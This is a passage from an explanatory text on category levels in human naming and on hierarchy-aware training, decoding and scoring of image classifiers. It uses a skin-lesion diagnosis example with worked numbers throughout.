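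Children appear to learn basic categories early. When three-year-olds had to choose the two pictures out of three that were "the same kind of thing", they were right 99% of the time if the pair shared a basic name, as two cats do, and 55% of the time if the pair shared only a broad category, as a cat and a fish do.

### Cue validity and category utility

Rosch and colleagues proposed using cue validity to identify the basic level from the attributes themselves. Cue validity is the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute, or P(c | f). For example, the cue validity of wings for "bird" is the probability that a thing with wings is a bird. They expected the sum of these values over a category's attributes to be highest at the basic level, because members of broad categories have few attributes in common and narrow categories share most of theirs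 with their neighbours.

But every bird is also an animal, so a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as a bird. For any fixed list of attributes, the broadest category therefore scores at least as high as the others. Rosch and colleagues addressed this problem in a footnote, saying that their total is not a true probability because it also reflects how many attributes a category's members share. The result then depends heavily on which attributes researchers choose to count.

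Reversing the probability doesn't help. The chance that a member of the category has the attribute, P(f | c), tends to be highest for the narrowest category. A robin is more likely to be able to fly than a bird in general, since some birds can't.

Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, started from what a category is for. They proposed that its value is the improvement it brings in guessing an object's features. Suppose someone knows only how common a feature is and guesses that it is present with that same frequency, P(f). The guess and the feature will coincide with probability P(f)². Once the person learns that the object belongs to category c, this rises or falls to P(f | c)². The change applies only to objects in the category, so its average over all objects is smaller by a factor of P(c). Adding up the changes for all features gives the category utility:

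CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²]

In Corter and Gluck's example, a third of newspapers are tabloids. All newspapers use black ink, while 90% of tabloids and 60% of newspapers in general have a picture on the cover. The category utility of "tabloid" is then:

0.33 × [(1² − 1²) + (0.9² − 0.6²)] = 0.33 × 0.45 ≈ 0.15

The ink adds nothing, although every tabloid has it, because a reader could have predicted it for any newspaper.

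The formula puts very broad and very narrow categories at a disadvantage, because a very broad category applies often but barely improves the guesses, while a very narrow one improves them a great deal but seldom applies. Corter and Gluck calculated the measure from Rosch and colleagues' attribute lists, which were published for only three of the taxonomies.

| Taxonomy | Broad | Basic | Narrow |
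|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Furniture | 0 | 1.54 | 0.84 |
| Musical instruments | 0 | 1.37 | 0.71 |

The zeros arise because these calculations treated furniture as the whole population, so learning that an item is furniture improves no guesses. To make the test fairer, Corter and Gluck doubled each population by adding an imaginary broad category with entirely different features. The basic name was then best in only five of nine comparisons, and "fruit" beat "apple", "peach" and "grapes". They suspected that the imaginary categories made the broad names look too distinctive. When they let the contrasting category share two of fruit's features, "apple" and "peach" beat "fruit" again.

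So the best level depends on what else the object might have been. Rosch and colleagues noted that if the only things in the world were very short Phillips screwdrivers, small differences in length could mark basic categories. They thought this might describe a specialised machine but not the mind of a human expert. A skin-lesion classifier is close to such a machine. Every image it receives shows a lesion, so the label "lesion" has a category utility of zero for the classifier, although it would be informative in a general photo collection.

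### Experts and unusual objects

One student in the original experiments had been an aircraft mechanic. Most students listed few attributes for aeroplanes, but he listed many, and he pictured the undersides and engines instead of the usual side view. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested this kind of difference systematically in three experiments. Each involved 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years' experience, and many took part in more than one experiment. Each group served as novices in the other's field.

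Dog and bird experts listed almost as many new attributes for narrow names such as "robin" as they had for "bird", but only in their own field. In the second experiment, experts named pictures of four dogs and four birds, mixed in with 78 pictures of other things. They used the narrow name 57% of the time in their own field and 21% of the time in the other. Most of the shift came from the bird experts, who used narrow names for 74% of the birds, while the dog experts used them for 40% of the dogs.

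Tanaka and Taylor attribute the gap to what the two groups do. Birdwatchers practise identifying species at a glance, while dog experts tend to handle, train or breed one or two breeds, and only one of the dog experts had worked directly with the breeds in the pictures. People who know a subject equally well may therefore prefer different levels because they use their knowledge differently.

The third experiment was a speed test like the one by Rosch and colleagues. Average times in milliseconds for correct matches were:

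| Group and pictures | Narrow name | Basic name | Broad name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |
| Bird experts, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |

In their own field, experts were about as fast with "robin" or "beagle" as with "bird" or "dog". Tanaka and Taylor think the narrow level had become as easy to use as the basic level, not that the basic level had moved, since dogs of all breeds still share a general shape. The three experiments involved only 31 people and two kinds of animal, but research on other populations is consistent with these results. Tanaka and Taylor cite a 1978 study by Dougherty in which Tzeltal Maya people identified common plants at the level of "oak" rather than "tree". A dermatologist and a family doctor reading the same classifier output might likewise find different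 levels natural.

The preferred level can also vary within one category. Rosch and colleagues predicted that people would recognise a penguin as a penguin before they recognised it as a bird. According to Tanaka and Taylor, later experiments by Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn (1984) and by Murphy and Brownell (1985) confirmed that people categorise atypical objects, such as penguins and racing cars, faster by their narrow names. A penguin looks so unlike other birds that the label "penguin" is both distinctive and informative. Psychologists therefore use the term "entry level" for the level at which someone first identifies a particular object. The entry level is usually the basic level, but it can fall at different depths in different branches of a taxonomy, so a developer who wanted labels to match people's habits couldn't cut the whole taxonomy at one depth.

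### When the broad category comes first

Experiments that hardly involve words have cast doubt on the claim that people recognise the basic category first. Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, flashed photographs for 26 milliseconds and asked people to lift a finger from a pad if they saw a target. The target was any animal in some rounds and a bird or a dog in others. Across 36 sets of results, 18 for birds and 18 for dogs, people took 40 to 65 milliseconds longer to detect a bird or a dog than to detect any animal. Most of their mistakes in the bird and dog rounds were responses to other animals.

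A second experiment, with 14 people, varied the photographs that did not show the target. When none of these photographs showed other animals, people detected dogs as fast as they had detected animals in general. The extra time in the first experiment therefore seems to come from ruling out similar alternatives. A person who only has to tell dogs from buildings and landscapes can respond to anything that looks like an animal.

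Macé and colleagues argue that earlier experiments favoured the basic level because they involved language, and connecting an object with its name takes time. If so, the two sets of results are compatible. People may detect that something is an animal before they can tell that it is a dog, yet find the word "dog" more quickly than the word "animal". The findings about naming are more relevant to an AI system that produces labels, although reacting to a brief warning is more like the finger-lifting task.

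Newer evidence suggests that the brain draws finer distinctions when a task requires them. Poncet, Batziou and Chakravarthi (2025), in *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people looking at birds, other animals and vehicles. When people had to decide whether a picture showed an animal, the researchers could not distinguish the signals for birds from those for other animals. When they had to decide whether it showed a bird, the signals separated after about 250 milliseconds. The analysis covered 17 people. Each picture appeared only once, so repeated images can't explain the difference.

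### Do vision-language models prefer basic names?

In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested the level at which two models name things. The models were Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct (11B) and Molmo 7B-D, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The test used 28,250 photographs from Ecoset, a collection of images sorted into 565 categories that people often name and can easily picture. The models had to describe the main subject of each photograph "in minimal words", and a program checked whether the answer contained the name of the photograph's category.

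Llama used basic names in 60% of its answers and Molmo in 52%. Sawyer and colleagues then prompted the models to name the kind of expert who would know about the object, say that they were one, and describe the object in that role. The rates fell to 54% and 49%. The researchers conclude that the models, like people, tend to use basic names, but do so less when answering as experts.

The matching method makes both conclusions less secure, because the true share of basic names could be higher or lower than reported. An answer such as "dining chair" counts as basic because it contains "chair", although the name is narrower. An answer may also fail to match because it uses a synonym, describes something else in the photograph or is wrong. A model that mistook a wolf for a dog would have chosen a basic name, but the program would not count it. Sawyer and colleagues treat all non-matching answers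 as broader or narrower names, but they did not sort them.

Their benchmark is also hard to justify. They reason that people use the basic level most often, and take any rate above 50% as evidence of a human-like preference. But with three levels, one could be the most common with little more than a third of the answers. If the benchmark is how people behave, 50% is far too low, since about 99% of the names in the experiment by Rosch and colleagues were basic. That comparison isn't quite fair either, because those students saw clear pictures of single objects and the researchers classified their answers by level.

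The fall in basic names under the expert prompt may have a more mundane cause. Answers were limited to 30 tokens (words or fragments of words), and the prompt made the models use some of them to introduce themselves. One answer began "Marinier. I am a Marinier" before it described a black anchor with a yellow rope. That answer still contained "anchor", but others may have ended before they named the object. Even without this problem, the fall would show a shift like that of the bird experts only if narrower names replaced the basic ones.

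A better test would sort every answer as broader, basic, narrower or wrong, and collect the names people give for the same photographs. It would also need newer models, since the two that Sawyer and colleagues tested date from 2024 and were small even then.

*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree with people on typical examples of colours but commonly use 21 colour terms, compared with the 11 basic terms found in studies of people. Some models kept to the core terms, while others added words for lightness to make finer distinctions. The choice of language model affected the names independently of how the system processed images.

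*A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (2026) compares the names that Claude and ChatGPT gave to groups of things with shared attributes. The two mostly agreed when a group had attributes of its own. When they differed, Claude tended to choose a more general name and ChatGPT a more specific one, though the specific name was not always relevant. The comparison was qualitative and covered a narrow task, but it is a reason not to assume that all models default to the same level of detail, especially since developers can train them to give more specific answers.

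### When the usual level suits the decision

Basic names suit many everyday decisions. The experiment on movements shows that people sit down on a kitchen chair in nearly the same way as on any other chair, so someone looking for a seat needs only "chair" and could do little with "furniture". For this purpose, the boundaries between basic categories are close to those of the decision partition.

Other decisions depend on distinctions that ordinary names don't make. "Mushroom" groups things that look alike and that people pick in the same way, but it covers both edible and deadly species. Many people would probably call any dark spot on their skin a "mole", so the name could cover both a harmless nevus and a melanoma.

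Corter and Gluck's measure of category utility counts every feature equally because people's needs change, so almost any feature may be useful some day. This makes sense for judging a vocabulary that has to serve all purposes, but a reviewer with one decision to make has reason to count only the features that affect it.

Suppose a clinic sees the seven diagnoses in the same proportions as the probabilities in the running example. If the only feature that counts is whether the lesion needs a biopsy, which is true of the three malignant diagnoses, the values are:

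- "malignant": 0.60 × (1² − 0.60²) ≈ 0.38
- "melanoma": 0.25 × (1² − 0.60²) = 0.16

"Malignant" does better because it answers the biopsy question for more patients. Suppose that each of the seven diagnoses also has three visible features that no other diagnosis has, and that these count as much as the need for a biopsy. The value of "malignant" rises to 0.62 and that of "melanoma" to 0.75, so the narrower name becomes the better one even though the patients and the biopsy decision are the same. The extra features make "melanoma" describe the lesion's appearance better, which helps someone learning to recognise lesions but not a doctor who only has to decide whether to take a sample.

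## Scoring mistakes by their distance in a hierarchy

A program that mistakes a melanoma for a basal cell carcinoma has at least found a cancer, while one that mistakes it for a mole has not. Most classifiers learn from a formula, cross-entropy, that makes no distinction between these mistakes. For each training example, the loss is

L = −log p(C)

where C is the correct class and p(C) is the probability the network gave it. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. Suppose two networks look at a melanoma and each give "melanoma" a probability of 0.25. One puts the other 0.75 on basal cell carcinoma and the other puts it on nevus. Both have a loss of 1.39 (with natural logarithms), because the formula contains only the probability of the correct class. Ordinary accuracy ignores the difference too.

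The organisers of the ImageNet competition, which drove much of the progress in image recognition, used to score entries by how far their mistakes lay from the correct class in a hierarchy. They dropped the measure in 2012 because it ranked the entries in the same order as plain error rates did. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) found that networks from the following years made far fewer mistakes, but that the remaining ones were about as severe as before.

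Bertinetto and colleagues measured severity using the lowest common ancestor of two classes, which is the most specific category that contains both. The distance between the classes is that category's height, the number of steps down to its furthest leaf. In the running example's malignancy tree, melanoma and basal cell carcinoma meet at "malignant", so their distance is 1. Melanoma and nevus meet only at the root, so their distance is 2. In the cell-of-origin tree, melanoma and nevus meet at "melanocytic", so their distance is 1.

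### Putting the tree into the training formula

Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two replacements for cross-entropy. Hierarchical cross-entropy splits the probability of a leaf into a chain of choices, one for each step down the tree:

p(C) = Π p(C⁽ˡ⁾ | C⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾)

C⁽⁰⁾ is the leaf, C⁽¹⁾ is its parent, and so on up to the root. In the malignancy tree, the network in the running example gives "malignant" a probability of 0.60, and "melanoma" 0.25/0.60, or about 0.42, if the lesion is malignant. Multiplying the two gives back 0.25. The loss then adds up the logarithms with a separate weight for each step:

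L = −Σ λ(C⁽ˡ⁾) log p(C⁽ˡ⁾ | C⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾), with λ(C) = exp(−α h(C))

Here h(C) is the depth of a category below the root, and the developer chooses α. If α is 0, all the weights are 1 and the formula is ordinary cross-entropy. As α increases, the lower steps count less compared with the upper ones.

Suppose the lesion is a melanoma and α is 0.5, which gives the step to "malignant" a weight of 0.61 and the step to "melanoma" a weight of 0.37. The example network's loss is 0.61 × 0.51 + 0.37 × 0.88, or about 0.63. A second network that also gives melanoma a probability of 0.25, but gives all malignant diagnoses together only 0.30, has a loss of 0.80. Ordinary cross-entropy is 1.39 for both networks.

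The other replacement, soft labels, leaves the formula alone and changes the answer that the network has to match. Cross-entropy normally compares the network's output with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Soft labels give each class A a share of the target that shrinks with its distance from the correct class C:

y(A) = exp(−β d(A, C)) / Σ exp(−β d(B, C)), where B runs over all the classes

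The distance d between two classes is the height of their lowest common ancestor divided by the height of the whole tree, so in the lesion trees it is 0, 0.5 or 1. The loss is −Σ y(A) log p(A). A very large β gives the ordinary target, and a β close to 0 makes all classes almost equally correct.

With β = 4 and the malignancy tree, the target probabilities for a melanoma are 0.74 for melanoma, 0.10 for each of the other two malignant diagnoses and 0.014 for each benign one. The cell-of-origin tree raises the target for a nevus, a harmless mole, to 0.11, so the network would be trained to give that diagnosis an 11% probability when shown a melanoma.

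### Better mistakes or more mild ones?

Bertinetto and colleagues tested both methods on two sets of photographs. One, tieredImageNet-H, has 608 classes of everyday things, arranged in a tree of height 13 taken from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. The other, iNaturalist 2019, has 1,010 species arranged by biological classification. They used the same small network, ResNet-18, in every test. In the table, HXE stands for hierarchical cross-entropy.

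| Photographs and training method | Wrong answers | Average distance, wrong answers only | Average distance, all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| tieredImageNet-H, cross-entropy | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| tieredImageNet-H, HXE (α = 0.5) | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| tieredImageNet-H, soft labels (β = 5) | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| iNaturalist, cross-entropy | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| iNaturalist, HXE (α = 0.1) | 44.0% | 2.33 | 1.03 |
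| iNaturalist, HXE (α = 0.5) | 52.1% | 2.16 | 1.13 |
| iNaturalist, soft labels (β = 30) | 44.0% | 2.35 | 1.03 |
| iNaturalist, soft labels (β = 10) | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |

The strong settings make less severe mistakes than cross-entropy on average, but they make more of them. The last column includes correct answers, which have a distance of 0, so it reflects both the number of mistakes and their severity. By this measure, the strong settings do worse than cross-entropy on both sets.

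In *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) sorted mistakes by distance and found that the average had fallen in the networks with strong settings mainly because those networks made new mild mistakes. Nearly all the severe mistakes were still there. Suppose a classifier makes 20 mistakes, ten at distance 1 and ten at distance 2, for an average of 1.5. If it then makes 20 more mistakes at distance 1, the average falls to 1.25, although nobody would prefer the result.

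This criticism doesn't apply to the gentle settings, which lowered the average distance on iNaturalist without adding mistakes. But the advantage was small, and it disappeared when Karthik and colleagues prepared the photographs in a way that raised accuracy for every method. Plain cross-entropy then had an average distance of 0.96 over all photographs, compared with 0.98 for soft labels with β = 30.

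Garg, Sani and Anand (2022) point out in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* that averaging over all photographs has its own weakness, because it rewards a model for making fewer mistakes, however bad the remaining ones are. They argue that the fair test is whether severity falls while the error rate stays the same. Their method trains a classifier for every level of the tree on shared features, and pushes each broad classifier to match the summed probabilities of the finer one below it. On iNaturalist, it kept the error rate at 36.4% and lowered the average distance of mistakes from 2.39 to 2.28. On tieredImageNet-H, it made almost no difference (7.05 to 7.03). Most classes in that tree have no other classes close to them, so even the mildest mistake often counts as several steps.

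Soft labels also worsened calibration, which matters to anyone using the probabilities to make decisions. On tieredImageNet-H, Karthik and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 1.6% for cross-entropy and 59% for soft labels with β = 5. Rescaling the outputs reduced the soft-label error to 11%. Some loss of calibration is expected because soft labels give the correct class only part of the probability, even when the label is certain. Hierarchical cross-entropy was much better calibrated than soft labels, with errors between 1.5% and 6.3%.

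### What newer training methods have changed

The 2019 experiments suggested that milder mistakes cost accuracy. Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026), in *When Labels Have Structure*, report that a loss built on the hierarchy can raise accuracy instead. Their network produces a score for every category in the tree, and the probability of a broad category includes the probabilities of everything below it. The target then runs up the tree from the correct leaf. With their setting d = 0.5, the target for a melanoma would be 0.5 on "melanoma", 0.25 on "malignant" and 0.25 on "lesion". Since "lesion" always has a probability of 1, its term vanishes and the loss is

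L = −0.5 log p(melanoma) − 0.25 log p(malignant)

This is close to the older formula, since Garg and colleagues show that hierarchical cross-entropy is also a weighted sum of ordinary cross-entropies at different levels. With α = 0.5, its weights in the lesion tree would be 0.37 for the leaf and 0.24 for the broad category.

Chan and colleagues compared their loss with cross-entropy for six types of network on three sets of photographs. Their loss gave higher accuracy in 15 of the 18 combinations, and the average gain over all 18 was 4.66 percentage points. The three exceptions all used ResNet-34. The figures below, from a closer comparison using ResNet-50 on photographs of 555 classes of birds, show how much of the gain could come from the hierarchy.

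| Training method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59.1% |
| Chan and colleagues' loss | 67.9% |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy (α = 0.5) | 69.6% |
| Cross-entropy with uniform smoothing | 71.5% |
| Chan and colleagues' loss with uniform smoothing | 73.2% |

Uniform smoothing accounts for most of the improvement here, even though it gives every wrong class the same small share of the target and uses no hierarchy. The older hierarchical loss also beat plain cross-entropy in this test, so it doesn't always reduce accuracy. Its effect may depend on where training starts. These networks started from random values, whereas the 2019 ones had already been trained on ImageNet. When Chan and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of a large pretrained network, hierarchical cross-entropy with α = 0.5 cut accuracy on the birds from 83.5% to 64.9%, and their own loss raised it to 85.0%.

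Their evidence that the loss makes mistakes milder is weaker. On photographs of aircraft, the ResNet-50 trained with their loss did at least as well as the one trained with cross-entropy on 59 of 70 aircraft families. But it also identified the exact aircraft model correctly more often, so the result could come from fewer mistakes rather than milder ones.

*H2EDL* (Liu and Zhuang, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because accuracy at the leaves was about equal. It puts a small classifier at every fork of the tree. Each classifier produces probabilities for the branches and an estimate of how much evidence supports them, so the system can report high confidence that an aircraft is a Boeing 737 but low confidence about which version. On aircraft, 46.2% of its wrong answers still had the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for ordinary cross-entropy.

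Another test used DERM12345, a collection of skin images with 40 diagnoses in a four-level tree. The severity of mistakes improved less there, but calibration error at the leaves fell from 31.4% to 16.4%. The estimates of evidence seem to explain that drop, since a version with the same tree and ordinary probabilities had an error of 31.7%.

For a developer, their most useful finding may be that in 70–74% of the wrong diagnoses, the network had already chosen the wrong one of the four broadest groups of lesion. When the researchers supplied the right group, accuracy at the most specific level rose from about 57% to about 79%. None of the methods they compared improved that choice much, and better distinctions among the subtypes would have left most of the errors uncorrected.

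A tree can also use incomplete labels. Skin archives contain cases that a doctor confirmed as melanocytic but never classified further. Liu and Zhuang imitated this by replacing three quarters of the training labels with the name of the broadest group. Accuracy in choosing that group fell by 0.4 percentage points for their system, 3.7 for an ordinary classifier that treated all the subtypes in the group as equally likely, and 3.8 for one that discarded the incomplete cases. The tree brought no advantage at the leaves, where accuracy fell to 51.2% for their system and 52.0% for the classifier that discarded the incomplete cases.

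Biologists have the same problem when they label cells, because one laboratory may write "T cell" where another writes "CD4+ T cell". *Improving atlas-scale single-cell annotation models with hierarchical cross-entropy loss* (Cultrera di Montesano, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) presents a loss for such mixed labels. Despite its name, the loss differs from Bertinetto and colleagues' formula. Chan and colleagues describe it as adding up the probabilities of the subtypes, so a network that predicts the narrower name also gets credit for the broader one.

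The 2019 formula is still in use too. *Leveraging Multimodality for Real-Time Classification of Transients and Variables* (2026) applies a weighted version to objects in the night sky that change in brightness. In medicine, *Hierarchical Classification for Improved Histopathology Image Analysis* (2026) trains a model on broad and fine diagnoses of stomach biopsies together and adds a loss term that keeps the two levels consistent.

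### Choosing the name with the least expected cost

Karthik and colleagues proposed leaving the training alone and changing only how the system picks its answer. Instead of the most probable class, their rule, which comes from classical decision theory, reports the class k with the lowest expected cost:

R(k) = Σ D(k, j) p(j), where j runs over all the classes

D(k, j) is the cost of answering k when the truth is j, and they set it to the distance in the tree. The running example shows what this does. If the system reports "nevus" and uses the cell-of-origin tree, the true diagnosis is melanoma with probability 0.25, at distance 1, and something outside the melanocytic group with probability 0.45, at distance 2. The expected cost is 0.25 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.15. The same calculation for every diagnosis gives:

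| Reported diagnosis | Cell-of-origin tree | Malignancy tree |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1.20 | **1.15** |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Actinic keratosis or intraepithelial carcinoma | 1.45 | 1.25 |
| Nevus | **1.15** | 1.30 |
| Benign keratinocytic lesion | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Dermatofibroma | 1.92 | 1.57 |
| Vascular lesion | 1.93 | 1.58 |

For the same patient, photograph and seven probabilities, the system reports a harmless mole (nevus) with the cell-of-origin tree and a melanoma with the malignancy tree. In a tree like this, the expected penalty is 2 minus the probability of the diagnosis minus the probability of its group, so a diagnosis scores better when the others in its group are probable. The cell-of-origin tree groups nevus with melanoma, while the malignancy tree groups it with three improbable benign lesions.

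The choice of tree is therefore a judgement about consequences, even if its designer was thinking only of biology. Putting nevus next to melanoma means treating confusion between them as a minor mistake. Details of the tree can matter as much as its overall structure. If the developer regards actinic keratosis as a precursor of cancer, as some authors do, and moves it to the benign side, the expected penalty for "nevus" falls to 1.15, that for "melanoma" rises to 1.30, and the malignancy tree also selects "nevus". The distances matter too. In the original malignancy tree, "melanoma" has a lower expected penalty than "nevus" only if the penalty for a mistake across groups is more than 1.25 times that for a mistake within a group.

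On real photographs the rule seldom changes the top answer. Karthik and colleagues prove that it never does when one class has a probability above 0.5, whatever the shape of the tree. Switching from that class to another at distance d moves the answer d further from the true class if the original answer was right, and at most d closer if it was wrong. Since the original answer is right more than half the time, switching increases the expected distance.

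The rule mostly improves the guesses after the first. In Garg and colleagues' experiments on iNaturalist, it left an ordinary network's error rate almost unchanged (36.4% before and 36.5% after), but lowered the average distance of the network's five best guesses from 1.97 to 1.32. In the lesion example with the malignancy tree, a doctor reading the list sees the three malignant diagnoses first, and nevus drops to fourth. The rule doesn't change the probabilities, so it doesn't harm calibration.

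### Costs that come from the decision

Distance in a tree is the same in both directions, so calling a melanoma a mole gets the same penalty as calling a mole a melanoma. In the earlier biopsy example, however, a missed cancer was 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy. Suppose a lesion has a 0.90 probability of being a mole and a 0.10 probability of being a melanoma. With that ratio, the doctor should take a sample, but the rule reports "mole" with any tree because 0.90 is above 0.5. Making some branches longer than others, as Karthik and colleagues suggest for future work, wouldn't help, because the argument about switching holds for any branch lengths.

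Tree distance also penalizes mistakes that don't affect the decision. Confusing melanoma with basal cell carcinoma makes no difference to a doctor deciding on a biopsy, but the distance between them is 1 in the malignancy tree and 2 in the other. Bertinetto and colleagues motivate their work by noting that, for a self-driving car, mistaking a person for a tree is much worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. But a taxonomy that first divides things into living and non-living would treat the lamppost mistake as worse, because people and trees are both alive.

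D can instead hold the losses from the decision itself, since the rule works with any table of losses, including an asymmetric one. For the biopsy, the table needs only two nonzero values, and every malignant diagnosis then has a far lower expected loss than any benign one.

Defenders of trees can reply that developers often don't know how serious each mistake will be when they build a system, or that the seriousness differs from one user to the next. Someone would also have to rate every possible mistake. A table of these ratings for 608 classes has about 369,000 entries, excluding the zeros on its diagonal, and a tree fills them all in at once. For a general photo collection with no particular user in mind, it is hard to see what else a developer could do.

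This reply is more convincing for scoring a general-purpose system than for running one in a clinic, where the users and their decisions are known. It also counts against building the penalties for mistakes into the training formula, where they are hard to change later. In *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) also observe that these penalties may be unknown during training, and conclude that developers should apply them afterwards to the finished network's probabilities. Each clinic can then use its own table of penalties.

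Experiments with scrambled trees support the same conclusion. Bertinetto and colleagues trained networks with a randomly shuffled tree, and distances in that tree were much larger than distances in the real one had been. A network learns from how things look, and groups with no visual basis seem to be harder for it to learn. Melanomas and moles can look very alike, so a tree that separates them for good medical reasons may be somewhat harder to learn too. Karthik and colleagues also shuffled the classes, and found that their rule still sharply reduced the distances of the best guesses, because it uses the tree only after training.

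Plaud and colleagues add that the best answer to report depends on how it will be scored. Researchers often report the most probable leaf and then grade it by its distance from the truth, but that leaf is the best choice only when the score simply counts errors. Plaud and colleagues worked out the best choice for several scores, including some that allow a broader category as the answer. Their choices improved on the average of the usual methods by 1% to 5% for most scores and by 10% for the severity of mistakes. The gains were larger when the researchers blurred the photographs, which made the network less certain, because any sensible rule gives the same answer when the network is nearly certain.

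### Precision and recall in a tree

A score should give partial credit to an answer that is right but less specific than the truth. One simple method is to count the steps shared by the path from the root to the answer and the path from the root to the truth. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) describes two faults in this method. If the true label is a broad category, a perfect answer gets less than full marks. The method also gives some answers of different quality the same score. For a melanoma, "malignant" and "basal cell carcinoma" get equal credit, though only the first is true.

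Hierarchical precision and recall avoid both faults by using two numbers. They compare two lists, one containing the answer and all the categories above it, and the other containing the true category and all the categories above it. Precision is the share of the answer's list that also appears in the true category's list, and recall is the share of the true category's list that also appears in the answer's.

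Suppose the truth is melanoma and the system answers "malignant". In the malignancy tree, the answer's list is {lesion, malignant} and the truth's list is {lesion, malignant, melanoma}. Both items in the answer's list are correct, so precision is 2/2 = 1. They cover two of the three items in the truth's list, so recall is 2/3. Other answers for the same lesion score as follows:

| Answer | Precision | Recall |
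|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1 | 1 |
| Malignant | 1 | 0.67 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Lesion | 1 | 0.33 |
| Benign | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Nevus | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An answer loses precision when it contains something false and recall when it leaves something out. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a system that always answered "lesion" would have perfect precision. Researchers often combine the two in hierarchical F1, their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). The answer "malignant" has a hierarchical F1 of 0.80. Plaud and colleagues also use versions that give more weight to precision or to recall.

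These scores, like distances, depend on the tree. In the cell-of-origin tree, "nevus" shares two of its three items with "melanoma" and scores 0.67 on both measures. Even in the malignancy tree, "benign" scores higher on precision than "nevus", although a doctor who believed either label would leave the cancer untreated.

### Grading answers in free text

Vision-language models are harder to grade because they answer in free text. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is shown a Norway spruce and answers "I see a conifer". A program that looks for the words "Norway spruce" marks this as wrong. With hierarchical scores, the answer has perfect precision and loses only some recall. In another example, the answer "a mode of transport" for a photograph of a train has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.75.

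To compute these scores, the program must first find the place in the tree that matches the answer. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use CLIP, a model that measures how similar texts and images are, to rank all the category names by their similarity to the answer. The program then searches the answer for one of the ten most similar names, then for any other name in the tree, and then for shorter runs of words that match. If several names remain about equally similar, it looks for a category that contains several of them. If that fails, it takes the most similar name.

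The researchers checked this procedure on 416 answers that they had placed in the tree by hand. It found the exact category for 47.1% of them, compared with 17.5% for a search for identical text. Many of the misses were close to the correct category, and the overall hierarchical F1 was 0.80. That is good enough to compare models over thousands of photographs, but a single grade may be wrong because the program misplaced the answer.

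The new scores changed the ranking of the eight models tested, which are now several generations old. When asked to name the species in photographs from iNaturalist, GPT-4 came first on every measure except hierarchical precision and F1, where Qwen-VL-Chat, a much smaller model, beat it. GPT-4 gave more specific answers, but more of that detail was false. LLaVA came last when only the exact name counted, but had high precision because its answers were often broad and true. The best model depends on the user. Someone keeping a list of rare species needs the exact name, while someone who only wants to avoid false information might prefer a model that gives broader answers.

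Scoring mistakes by their distance in a hierarchy could also separate the broader, narrower and wrong answers that Sawyer and colleagues did not distinguish in their test of basic-level names.

Averages over a large tree still need careful interpretation because some branches have more levels than others. An answer one step too broad loses a third of its recall if the correct answer's list has three items, but only a tenth if it has ten, even when the missing detail matters equally to the person asking. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues suggest that experts could give each step its own weight, but someone would again have to judge how much each distinction matters.

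## Classifiers that retreat to a broader category

A classifier that is unsure of the exact category can back off, which means reporting a broader category instead. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) gives the example of a brain scan for which a model assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant types of tumour. A system that answers only when one type reaches 0.50 will reject the scan, leaving the doctor without an answer. A system that can back off can report "malignant" with a probability of 0.99, the sum of the three.

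That scan is an easy case because nearly all the probability lies in one branch. The skin lesion in the running example is harder because its most probable leaf (nevus) is outside its most probable branch (malignant).

### Climbing until the probability is high enough

The simplest rule starts at the most probable leaf and moves to its parent, then to the parent's parent, until the summed probability reaches a threshold. Goren and colleagues call this Climbing. They compare it with an older rule, Max-Coverage, which searches the whole tree and reports the most specific category whose probability reaches the threshold, whichever branch it is in. The most specific category is the one with the fewest leaves below it. For the lesion, the two rules give these answers:

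| Threshold | Malignancy tree, Climbing | Malignancy tree, Max-Coverage | Cell-of-origin tree, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | Nevus | Nevus | Nevus |
| 0.35 | Benign | Malignant | Melanocytic |
| 0.50 | Lesion | Malignant | Melanocytic |
| 0.65 | Lesion | Lesion | Lesion |

With a threshold of 0.50, Climbing moves from "nevus" (probability 0.30) through "benign" (0.40) to the root. It can't return "malignant" at any threshold, because that category isn't above "nevus" in the tree. Max-Coverage returns "malignant" (0.60). On the cell-of-origin tree, both rules return "melanocytic" (0.55).

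The label "melanocytic" is probably correct and rules out five of the seven diagnoses, but it isn't enough to decide whether to biopsy, because the remaining two are melanoma and the ordinary mole.

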